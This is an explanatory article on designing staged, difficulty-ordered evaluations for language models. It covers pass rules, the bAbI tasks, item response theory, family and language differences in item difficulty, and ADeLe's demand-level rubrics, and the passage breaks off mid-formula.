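# Designing Staged Capability Evaluations for Language Models

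## What is a staged evaluation, and what is it for?

A staged evaluation is a set of tests arranged in stages of increasing difficulty, with a rule for deciding which stages a test taker has passed. Language exams for people commonly work this way, with a beginner's paper, an intermediate one and so on. Here the test takers are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers use the stages to see how ability grows as a model trains, or from one generation of models to the next.

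### Models, checkpoints and items

A language model takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure slightly adjusts the weights whenever the model's prediction of the next piece of text is off, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

Training has two main parts, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Given a question, it may well respond with another question, as if continuing a list of exam questions. During post-training, developers make the base model more useful by training it further on chosen examples, and by rewarding the outputs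 they want and penalising the ones they don't.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can test each one just as they would test the finished model. A score applies only to the checkpoint tested, because the same model can score very differently before and after post-training.

The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education, an American professional body for educational testing, defines an item roughly as any question or task on a test that calls for a response. An item for a language model also needs a scoring rule, such as that the answer must be the single word "office". A benchmark is a fixed collection of items that different teams can run on different models. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, so 600 correct answers out of 1,000 is an accuracy of 60%.

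*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks any such evaluation into selecting items, scoring each one, and aggregating the scores. Most benchmarks average the scores. A staged evaluation can score single items the same way, but the designer selects and groups them differently and handles the scores differently afterwards.

### Order, items and a pass rule

A staged evaluation needs a difficulty order, a set of items at each step, and a rule for passing. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that has all three, although it uses coloured grids instead of text. In each task, a hidden program turns one grid into another through a chain of operations, such as moving a shape up or filling it in. The test has eight levels in order of difficulty, and the chains tend to get longer from level to level. Each level has 10,000 tasks. For each task, the learner sees two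 to five before-and-after pairs from the same hidden program, then has to produce the "after" grid for a new starting grid, with every cell correct. A learner that solves at least 80% of a level's tasks goes on to the next level. If it solves fewer, the test ends. The seven learning systems that Baek and colleagues tried, including language models, all got stuck within the first two levels.

Each of these parts needs care. A chain that moves a shape right and then left again has two steps but leaves the shape where it started, so it would rank too high in the order. Baek and colleagues filter out such cases. Designers also choose the 80% mark, called a cut score, and a different choice would move learners up or down. They can judge the order from what the items require, or estimate it from results using item response theory, which models the difficulty of items and the ability of test takers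 together.

An invented example shows the benefit of a staged evaluation over a plain average. Suppose a test has 100 items in five stages of 20, and a model passes a stage if it answers at least 16 items correctly.

| Stage | Model A, correct of 20 | Model B, correct of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 5 (hardest) | 0 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
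| Stages passed | 3 | 0 |

The two models tie on a leaderboard, but their results by stage differ. More usefully, the stage results show where model A's ability runs out, so a developer knows what to work on and what to expect on new items. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores are often "descriptive but not diagnostic", and the 60% score is a good example.

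Model B is harder to summarize. "No stages passed" is correct under the rule but nearly useless as a description of a model that solved 13 of the 20 hardest items. Its abilities may be patchy, the designer may have put the items in the wrong order, or the model may have memorized some of the answers. A stage number loses information just as an average does, so it makes sense to publish the score for each stage next to it.

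### Following one model, or comparing many

Researchers who follow a single model through training run the same test on many checkpoints. The test needs items easy enough that an early checkpoint gets some of them right, and a format that a base model can handle before it is trained to follow instructions. It also needs enough items to distinguish a gain of a point or two between neighbouring checkpoints from chance, and it must take little enough compute to run dozens of times. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) illustrates how easy the items may have to be. Its benchmarks include simple science questions, which earlier work had found to separate the models of Pythia, a family of small open models. A benchmark that was too hard or too easy would not have been useful for comparing them.

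When a staged evaluation compares generations of models, the top stages have to stay out of reach of the newest model, which quickly becomes difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by early 2026 leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, and over 80% on graduate-level science questions. Recent models may also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes extra computing power, so a fair comparison has to fix, or at least report, how much computing power the testers allowed.

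One test rarely serves both purposes. A checkpoint from the first day of training could answer graduate science questions only by luck, while a current chatbot would get nearly all basic grammar questions right. But both purposes favour items that a computer can mark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends automatic benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, but says they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

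### How a score can mislead

A test can't distinguish between test takers when nearly all of them fail (a floor effect) or nearly all of them pass (a ceiling effect). A calculus exam would show a floor effect with six-year-olds, and a spelling test with words like "cat" would show a ceiling effect with adults. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) attributes these effects to giving all models the same fixed items, and argues that the most informative items for a model are those it gets right about half the time. A staged evaluation reduces the problem, since most models will have at least one stage near their level, but doesn't remove it. For example, levels three to eight of *BabyTheorist* can't yet be used to rank systems because none has reached them.

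Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a web page in the training data states that 17 × 24 = 408, a model may reproduce the answer without being able to multiply. Testing it on 17 × 26 would reveal this. In a staged evaluation, leaked items in stage five can make a model appear to have gained the stage five capability without the stage four one.

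Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, if the right answer on a reading test is always the last place named in the story, a program can get full marks by copying that name, and its score has little to do with reading.

### The bAbI tasks

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) was an early and influential attempt to test learning systems skill by skill, and it ran into most of these problems. It introduced twenty toy tasks, known as bAbI, and described them as prerequisites for any system that is to converse with a human. A simulator, much like an old text adventure game, moved a few characters between rooms, had them pick up and drop things, and printed the events as short sentences from a vocabulary of about 150 words. The system being tested then answered questions about the events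 with one word or a short list.

Task 1 requires one sentence. If Mary travelled to the office, she is in the office. Task 2 requires two sentences. If John is in the playground and picked up the football, the football is in the playground. Task 3 requires three. Other tasks cover counting, negation, pronouns, simple deduction (sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep), finding a route between rooms, and why a hungry person goes to the kitchen. Weston and colleagues took the idea from software testing, where programmers check small functions separately before checking combinations. A system passed a task if it reached 95% accuracy after training on 1,000 questions, though they called both numbers arbitrary. The tasks were only partly ordered by difficulty. Tasks 1 to 3 get progressively harder, and yes/no questions are a prerequisite for negation, but the design does not rank route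 finding against counting.

The tasks were hard at first. An LSTM, then a standard network for reading sequences, passed none of the twenty. The best system in the paper was a memory network, which stores the story's sentences and searches them for relevant ones. Training data that marked which sentences held each answer helped it pass sixteen tasks, but it failed at counting, lists, relative positions and route finding.

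The first full solution took less than two years. In December 2016, *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues) reported a network that passed all twenty tasks with an average error of 0.5%, though it trained on 10,000 questions per task, ten times the original allowance.

Weston and colleagues had warned from the start that a system able to solve the bAbI tasks need not be close to full reasoning. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a memory network on bAbI stories after replacing the real questions with random ones. Even without a usable question, the network got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. On counting it scored 85%, against 94% with the real question. For the task on the relative size of objects, they kept the question and scrambled the story, and the network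 scored 91%, against 93% with the real story, so that task hardly measured the ability to understand a description and reason from it.

In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) kept the simulator but combined skills that the original tasks had tested one at a time. A question might require tracking an object passed between several people while the story refers to its carrier only as "he". They trained systems on twelve of the original tasks, then tested them on both those tasks and the combinations. A network designed specially for bAbI fell from 99% on the original tasks to 36% on the combinations, while T5, a pretrained general language model, fell from over 99% to 67%. The near-perfect scores on the original tasks had hidden this gap of more than thirty points. More varied training stories raised T5's score to about 85%, but it still did worse on questions that needed many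 facts in unfamiliar combinations. It also often located a person correctly but failed yes/no questions about the same kind of fact.

### What a stage number takes for granted

Weston and colleagues argued that a system which fails one of their tasks will probably also fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. In other words, success on the harder task implies success on the easier one. Every staged evaluation that gives a model a single stage number makes the same assumption, that passing a later stage implies passing all the earlier ones.

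The assumption that a model that passes one stage also passes every earlier stage is a strong one. Five stages allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of passes and failures, and only six fit the assumption: passing none, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. If models keep to those six, "stage 3" is a complete record of what a model passed and failed, and a tester can stop at the first failure. If they don't, a tester who stops there will miss later stages that the model would have passed. *BabyTheorist* ends at the first failed level, so it cannot show that a learner who fails level two would have passed level five.

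One reason to expect the six patterns is that harder items often contain easier ones. A six-step program in *BabyTheorist* includes shorter programs, and a learner that can handle the whole program can presumably handle its parts. But this holds only if the learner solves the item the way the designer intended, and Kaushik and Lipton's networks evidently did not.

Designers also borrow the order of stages from human development, where Piaget's stages of childhood are the best-known model. But human development is not always so orderly. Dupoux (2018), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, called for tests at several levels of language that both infants and machines could take, but pointed out that infants do not finish one level before starting the next. They learn the meanings of some common words well before they finish learning the sounds of their language.

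The bAbI tasks supply some early counterexamples. The original memory network scored 100% on questions that chain two facts but 47% on yes/no questions that need only one. Weston and colleagues had not expected this and traced it to the network's scoring formula, which could not match a question, a fact and a yes/no answer all at once, a limitation human readers don't share. *BABILong* (2024) reused the tasks, mainly to hide their sentences inside long texts, and gave the first five tasks to 38 language models. With no extra text added, most models scored over 70% on task 5 (who gave what to whom), but only five did so on task 4 (which room lies north of which), although Weston and colleagues had introduced task 5 as a step up from task 4.

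Fang and colleagues use the term "ability inversion" for models that look strong on advanced tasks but are unreliable on basic ones such as counting. A few inversions do not necessarily invalidate a staged evaluation, since the order could still hold for most models and most stages. To check whether it does, a tester has to give every model every stage, including those above its first failure, and count how often the results fall outside the permitted patterns. Even if none did, the tester still wouldn't know whether models learn the abilities in that order, because a finished model that passes all five stages could have learned them in any order.

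## How can test results show how hard a question is?

Researchers estimate difficulty by giving the same items to many models and recording the outcomes in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that got it wrong.

However, this share depends on which models are in the table. Nearly every checkpoint from the first day of training would fail "What is the capital of Australia?", but hardly any current chatbot would. For this reason, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a measure of difficulty has to consider the capability of the models that solve or fail an item, as well as their number.

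The problem is worst when models have tried different items. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of programming contest problems that grows over time. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a table of results for 72 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, in which the older models had attempted only the first 713 or 880. Newer models tend to be more capable, so a problem added later can look easy merely because no weak model tried it.

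### The one-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) separates the difficulty of the item from the ability of the models. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model (1PL) or Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θ (theta) and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is 1/2. For a model of ability 1 and an item of difficulty −1, the difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the chance is 1/1.135, or 88%. The same calculation fills in the rest of this table:

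| | Item with b = −1 | Item with b = 1 | Item with b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = −1 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Model with θ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Model with θ = 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

The middle column shows why the share of models that fail an item is a misleading measure of its difficulty. The item's difficulty is fixed at 1, but 88% of models with ability −1 would fail it, compared with 12% of models with ability 3.

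IRT can rank items by difficulty even when some models haven't attempted every item. Suppose ten models of ability −1 and ten of ability 3 attempt item X, which has difficulty 1. About one of the weak models and nine of the strong ones solve it, so half of the twenty fail. Only the strong models attempt item Y, which has difficulty 2, and about seven solve it. Y is harder than X but has a lower failure rate, about 30% compared with 50%. IRT still ranks Y as harder because a model of ability 3 succeeds about 73% of the time on an item one unit below its ability, so Y's difficulty must be about 2. IRT estimates the models' abilities from the other items, which both groups attempted.

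*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated tables of test results in which items differed in difficulty and the missing results did not fall at random. In the worst case, ranking systems by plain average had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true ranking, while the correlation for IRT stayed above 0.99. The paper leaves testing on real answers, which are messier than simulated ones, to future work.

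When every model has attempted every item, the benefit is smaller. As *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement* explains, the number of right answers is usually enough to estimate an item's difficulty under the 1PL. The 1PL therefore puts the items in the same order as the failure share does, and changes only the distances between them. Those distances can still be useful, because equal steps in difficulty can change the failure share by different amounts. For models of ability 1, moving from difficulty 1 to 3 raises the failure share from 50% to 88%, but moving from 3 to 5 raises it only to 98%.

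### Discrimination and guessing

The 1PL treats all items as equally good at separating weak models from strong ones. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops this restriction by giving each item a discrimination, a, which multiplies the difference:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose two models with abilities 0 and 2 attempt an item of difficulty 1. If the item's discrimination, a, is 1, their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 73%. If a is 3, the chances are 5% and 95%, so a single answer nearly settles which model is stronger. If a is 0.2, they are 45% and 55%, and the item is almost useless for comparing the two. Low discrimination often points to a fault in the item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that many low-discrimination items in common benchmarks had the wrong answer marked as correct.

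Discrimination also changes what an ability estimate means. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that equally accurate models can end up with unequal ability estimates, because it matters whether a model's mistakes are on high-discrimination or low-discrimination items.

Under the 2PL, which of two items is harder can depend on the ability of the model being tested, which is awkward for a staged evaluation. Suppose item P has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and item Q has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A model of ability −1 has a 38% chance on P and a 5% chance on Q. A model of ability 2 has a 73% chance on P and a 95% chance on Q. Q is therefore harder for the weak model but easier for the strong one, so sorting the items by difficulty (b) gives the wrong order for the strong model. Only the 1PL guarantees the same order for every model, because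 it assumes that all items have the same discrimination.

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing parameter, c, the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a question with four options, c might be 0.25. A model of ability 1 would then have a 34% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty 3 and discrimination 1, compared with 12% under the formula without guessing. If researchers leave guessing out, lucky answers make hard multiple-choice items look easier than they are. Questions with open answers need the correction less, since few models will guess 408.

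### Estimating everything at once

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so software estimates them together. It starts with trial values and uses the formula to calculate the chance of a right answer for every cell in the table. If a model's chance on an item is 88%, a right answer in that cell counts as 0.88 and a wrong one as 0.12. The product of these numbers over the whole table is the likelihood, and the software adjusts the values until it can't raise the likelihood further. This raises the estimated ability of models that solve hard items and the estimated difficulty of items that only able models solve.

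The 2PL has N + 2M values to estimate for N models and M items (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026). In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the 2PL to the answers of 1,000 models on all 14,042 items of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They had to estimate about 29,000 values from about 14 million answers.

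Maximizing the likelihood causes two problems. First, an item that every model fails fits best with an infinite difficulty, so researchers usually add a prior, a mild assumption that values lie near the middle of the scale. Second, each additional model adds another unknown ability, so errors in the item estimates may not disappear as the number of models grows. Paquin and Jain avoid the second problem by averaging over the likely spread of abilities instead of estimating each one alongside the items.

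The scale's zero and unit are both arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves each difference θ − b, and so every prediction, unchanged. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers often fix the scale by setting the average ability to 0 and the typical spread to 1, but these depend on which models were tested. A difficulty of 1.5 from one study is therefore not comparable with 1.5 from another unless the studies share items or models that can link the scales. Without such a link, a cut-off such as "stage three starts at b = 1" applies only to the fit it came from.

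### Which models should be in the table?

The table needs both weak and strong models, because floor and ceiling effects hide differences between items too. Current chatbots, for example, would all pass both a simple grammar item and a simple addition item, so their results can't show which is harder. Items that every model fails can't be ranked either. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* notes that the items none of its 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. In Paquin and Jain's fit, abilities run from about −2 to 3 while difficulties run from −5 to 7, so no model was near the level of the most extreme items, and their difficulty estimates are extrapolations.

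With this in mind, Sun and colleagues ordered models by a public ranking, cut the ranking into intervals, took one model from each, and added a few from both ends. The resulting 12 models had between 1.7 billion and 397 billion weights, and each attempted every item up to 32 times. When they left out one model at a time and refitted the 1PL, the difficulties stayed stable.

Twelve models is still a small number. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable item values and rankings when there are few models or when abilities cluster in an unusual way. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports from the same work that 30 test takers were too few to recover item parameters well. Sun and colleagues estimate only one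 number per item instead of two or three, and their repeated attempts remove much of the luck from each model's result on each item. But even 32 attempts per model don't make up for having so few models.

Jiang and colleagues also recommend a check that any designer can run. The designer treats the fitted values as true, simulates a new table from them with the same number of models, fits that table, and checks whether the new fit recovers the original difficulties.

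Difficulty estimates are stable when they are based on many models. When Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models at random and fitted each half separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. *RIDE* (2025) added two weaker models to a fit based on 35, and the order of its 2,000 mathematics items barely changed. Neither result is evidence that the order would hold for a different kind of model, because random halves contain the same mix of models, and adding two models to 35 can't change the estimates much. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, which was meant for tracking pretraining, left post-trained models out of its fit. This was sensible, because an item may be hard for a base model only because the model hasn't learned to follow instructions.

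### Do models agree on what is hard?

Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability score for the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU and another for the rest. The two scores correlated at 0.965, so using a single score loses little information at this coarse level. The disagreements are easier to see in individual items.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for them in the answers of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. LSIRM stands for latent space item response model. It starts from the 1PL but also places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map, and lowers the chance of a right answer as the distance between model and item grows:

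log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty − distance

Two models of equal ability can therefore find the same two items hard in opposite orders, which the 1PL rules out.

Luo and colleagues then looked at which items ended up close together on the map. In several tasks, the items had sorted themselves by their correct answer. In a navigation task, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. The raw results for a task about who is lying show why:

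| Model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

BgGPT's results match those of a program that always answers "Yes", though the records list only whether each answer was right, not what it was. In this task, an item whose correct answer is "Yes" is trivial for BgGPT and impossible for Hebrew-Gemma. The item's average difficulty is somewhere in the middle, which doesn't reflect how hard it is for either model.

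Part of the pattern comes from the way testers score answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues compared two scoring methods using the same prompt. Items clustered more by correct answer when scoring was based on the model's most probable option label (such as "B") than when it was based on the full text of the options.

These preferences can also distort comparisons between models. One version of Phi, a small model, got 3,253 BBH items right, and a version of DeepSeek got 3,239. Their scores were nearly equal, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers, then removed that effect from the scores. Phi fell from 396th place to 814th, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The typical model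 moved 61 places.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. After a similar adjustment in the smaller experiment, the ranking of 17 models agreed less with the ranking obtained by scoring the option text (the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88). The adjustment does show that a ranking can depend heavily on a feature of the items unrelated to reasoning.

The correct answer doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues tested this on 100 models by predicting answers they had held out from the fit. Their baseline let each model have its own strengths by task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, about 6%, and the error fell in all ten splits of the data. So models differ in ways that overall ability and task don't explain, but these differences are modest.

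Some questions are easier for one family of models than for another, even among models of equal ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for such questions in five benchmarks, using five families of models, including Llama and Qwen. The same questions tended to turn up when they repeated the search on models from different owners, so the effect isn't just noise. They then scored the models on the half of the questions with the smallest family differences. The overall ranking barely changed, but among pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks. With random halves of the same size, 11% to 25% did. Zheng and Yang could not determine what the affected questions had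 in common.

### The same items in another language

Translation is a useful test of whether difficulty belongs to an item, because it changes the wording but not the task. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU in 7 languages. They fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL separately for each language, and for each subject area within Global MMLU. They then compared the item values across languages using Kendall's W. It is 1 when all languages put the items in the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated.

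| | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1PL) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing (3PL) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Difficulty carries over best, but agreement on arithmetic problems was only 0.54. Agreement was higher between related languages. The difficulty orders in German and Russian correlated at 0.72, while those in French and Telugu correlated at only 0.19.

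Some languages are harder for models overall, which would not change the order of the items by difficulty. To remove this effect, Dhar and colleagues aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of items whose rank varied least between languages. They then tested each remaining item. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Among the affected items, the shift changed the chance of success by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. An item from the middle of an English scale could easily belong in a different stage in Swahili.

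The study also gives a reason to prefer the 1PL, the simplest version of IRT. Dhar and colleagues used each version to pick the most informative half of the Global MMLU items in one language, then checked how well that half reproduced the full ranking of models in another language, using models left out of the fit. The correlation was 0.88 with the 1PL, 0.78 with the 2PL and 0.73 with the 3PL. The extra parameters in the 2PL and 3PL correct real faults, but here they also fitted peculiarities of one language. Choosing items by average accuracy worked as well as the 1PL, as expected when every model has answered every item. All the models had fewer than 20 billion weights, so rankings may agree better across languages for larger models, which often know more languages.

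### When is the order safe to use?

A staged evaluation only needs each stage to be harder than the one before it for the models it will test, which is much easier to achieve than putting every item in the correct order. Two items half a unit apart on the difficulty scale can swap places when they are translated or given to a different model family. But two stages of 20 items each, with average difficulties three units apart, will usually keep their order, because shifts that make some items harder tend to cancel out shifts that make others easier.

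Quirks don't cancel out when the items in a stage share them. If "No" happens to be the correct answer to most of the items in stage two, a model like BgGPT will fail stage two and may pass stage three, whatever its reasoning ability. Items that rely on the same passage or reward the same trick cause a similar problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that success on one such item predicts success on another even among models of equal ability, which violates an assumption of IRT. Designers can avoid some of these problems by balancing the correct answers within each stage and not building a stage around a single text.

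The most direct check is to fit the difficulties separately for the groups that matter, such as base and post-trained models, different families, or different languages, and compare the order of the stages. If every group gives the same order and the gaps between stages are large compared with the differences between groups, test results are a sound basis for the stages. If two groups give opposite orders, a combined fit still produces a single order, but this is an average that depends on how many models from each group were included. Adding more models in the same proportions makes the average more precise, but it still doesn't describe either group. The designer then has to report the groups separately or drop the items whose order differs between them, which may remove part of the ability the test was meant to measure.

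Results also can't show the difficulty of an item that no model has attempted, so a designer writing a new stage has to judge its difficulty another way, such as with a written rubric.

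## Can difficulty be rated without looking at who passes?

A rubric is a written guide that describes what an item might require at each level of demand. A rater reads the item and assigns the level whose description fits, without anyone having to attempt the item first.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built a large system of this kind called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

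### Eighteen rubrics

Eleven of ADeLe's 18 rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from natural sciences to everyday life. The other two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorized it. Volume is how long a competent person would need to finish the item. For example, a model that gets each of ten easy sums right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

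A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

Each rubric runs from 0 (the item doesn't need this at all) to 5+, with three example items per level. For knowledge, school stages are a natural way to separate the levels. A simplified rubric for natural sciences might look like this (the questions are invented):

| Level | Knowledge required | Example |
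|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Which of these words comes first in the alphabet? |
| 1 | Primary school | Do fish breathe with lungs or gills? |
| 2 | Lower secondary school | Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? |
| 3 | Upper secondary school | How many moles of water form when two moles of hydrogen burn? |
| 4 | Undergraduate degree | Why does a gas gain entropy when it expands into a vacuum? |
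| 5+ | Postgraduate study or research | Which grand unified theories do the limits on proton decay rule out? |

Different rubrics can rate the same item at very different levels. In a well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

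They collected 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. Rating every item on every rubric takes 289,944 judgements, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a check, five people rated a sample of items and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues call this figure a rank correlation in one place and an agreement index in another. The difference matters because a rater who set every level one too high would still have a perfect rank correlation.

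The ratings are useful even before any model takes the test. One benchmark drawn from civil service exams was meant to test logical reasoning, but its items also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Most of the 20 benchmarks hardly required modelling other minds.

### From demand levels to an ability score

A model may fail a chemistry item because of the algebra, so its average score on all items that need some natural science would be a misleading measure of how much natural science it knows. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an item towards the natural science score only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand for natural science. One of their items, about a 58-year-old man, has level 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences and 3 for verbal comprehension, so it counts only towards the applied science score.

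The next step is to calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The ability score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, 3,785 items remained after the natural science filter, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. This score means that the model has an even chance of answering items at that level correctly, not that it has mastered everything up to it.

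In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues describe two refinements. They add an artificial point with 0% success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. They also define the score as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which rules out negative scores. This area almost equals the level where the curve crosses 50% if the model gets nearly all the easiest items right, but it can be higher for a weak model. For example, a curve that starts at 73% at level 0 and crosses 50% at level 1 has an area of about 1.3.

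This kind of score has an advantage over accuracy because it doesn't depend on how many items the test has at each level. Llama got 62% of the natural science items right. If a tester added five hundred copies of the 699 level-5 items, Llama's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its score would stay the same. The score also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, unlike an ability estimate from item response theory.

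Eighteen of these scores make up a capability profile. Among the 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also did better on modelling other minds, though only about 300 items tested that.

### Predicting success on new items

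If demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each model's results. Its only inputs were each item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They compared it with two baselines that used the question's text, a random forest using word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

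The measure of accuracy here, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. These averages over the 15 models give more weight to the stronger ones:

| What is new | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the items | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
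| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted success only as well as the fine-tuned model, though training took four seconds instead of 300 hours (not counting the work of rating the items). The demand levels' advantage grew as the test tasks differed more from the training data. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

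These results show that a rater can learn something about an item's difficulty for a particular model before the model attempts it, provided the model has already answered many other rated items. They don't prove that each rubric measures the ability it names, because a predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is an ability, also did fairly well.

### The top of the scale

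Predictions on new benchmarks were better for GPT-4o (0.83) than for o1 (0.71), a stronger reasoning model that answered 84% of all items correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough for the strongest models. ADeLe has very few good items above level 5, and the best models still succeed fairly often at level 5.

This affects the ability scores too. Some are above 5, which means the curve crosses 50% beyond the last level that has any items. The score then depends heavily on the artificial point at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the current 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+. This would keep the old levels intact, but someone still has to write the harder items.

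### Items with several demands

ADeLe's filter removes items on which another demand is higher than the one being scored, but keeps those on which other demands are equally high. An item at level 3 for logic alone and an item at level 3 for logic, comprehension and spatial reasoning both count towards the logic score at level 3, although the second is probably harder. A test with many items of the second kind would give a lower logic score, so the score depends partly on the mix of items. Demands can also substitute for each other. A person can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so a blurred picture matters less if the sound is clear.

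In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use all of an item's demands at once. They wrote rubrics for 18 abilities relevant to work, such as planning and several kinds of memory, and had two models use them to rate about 19,500 benchmark items. They dropped two abilities on which the raters barely agreed and merged the other 16 into eight, because many of them nearly always occurred together.

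For each ability that an item requires, their method subtracts the demand level from the system's ability to get a margin. It then combines the margins:

combined margin = −(1/τ) × log(average of exp(−τ × margin))

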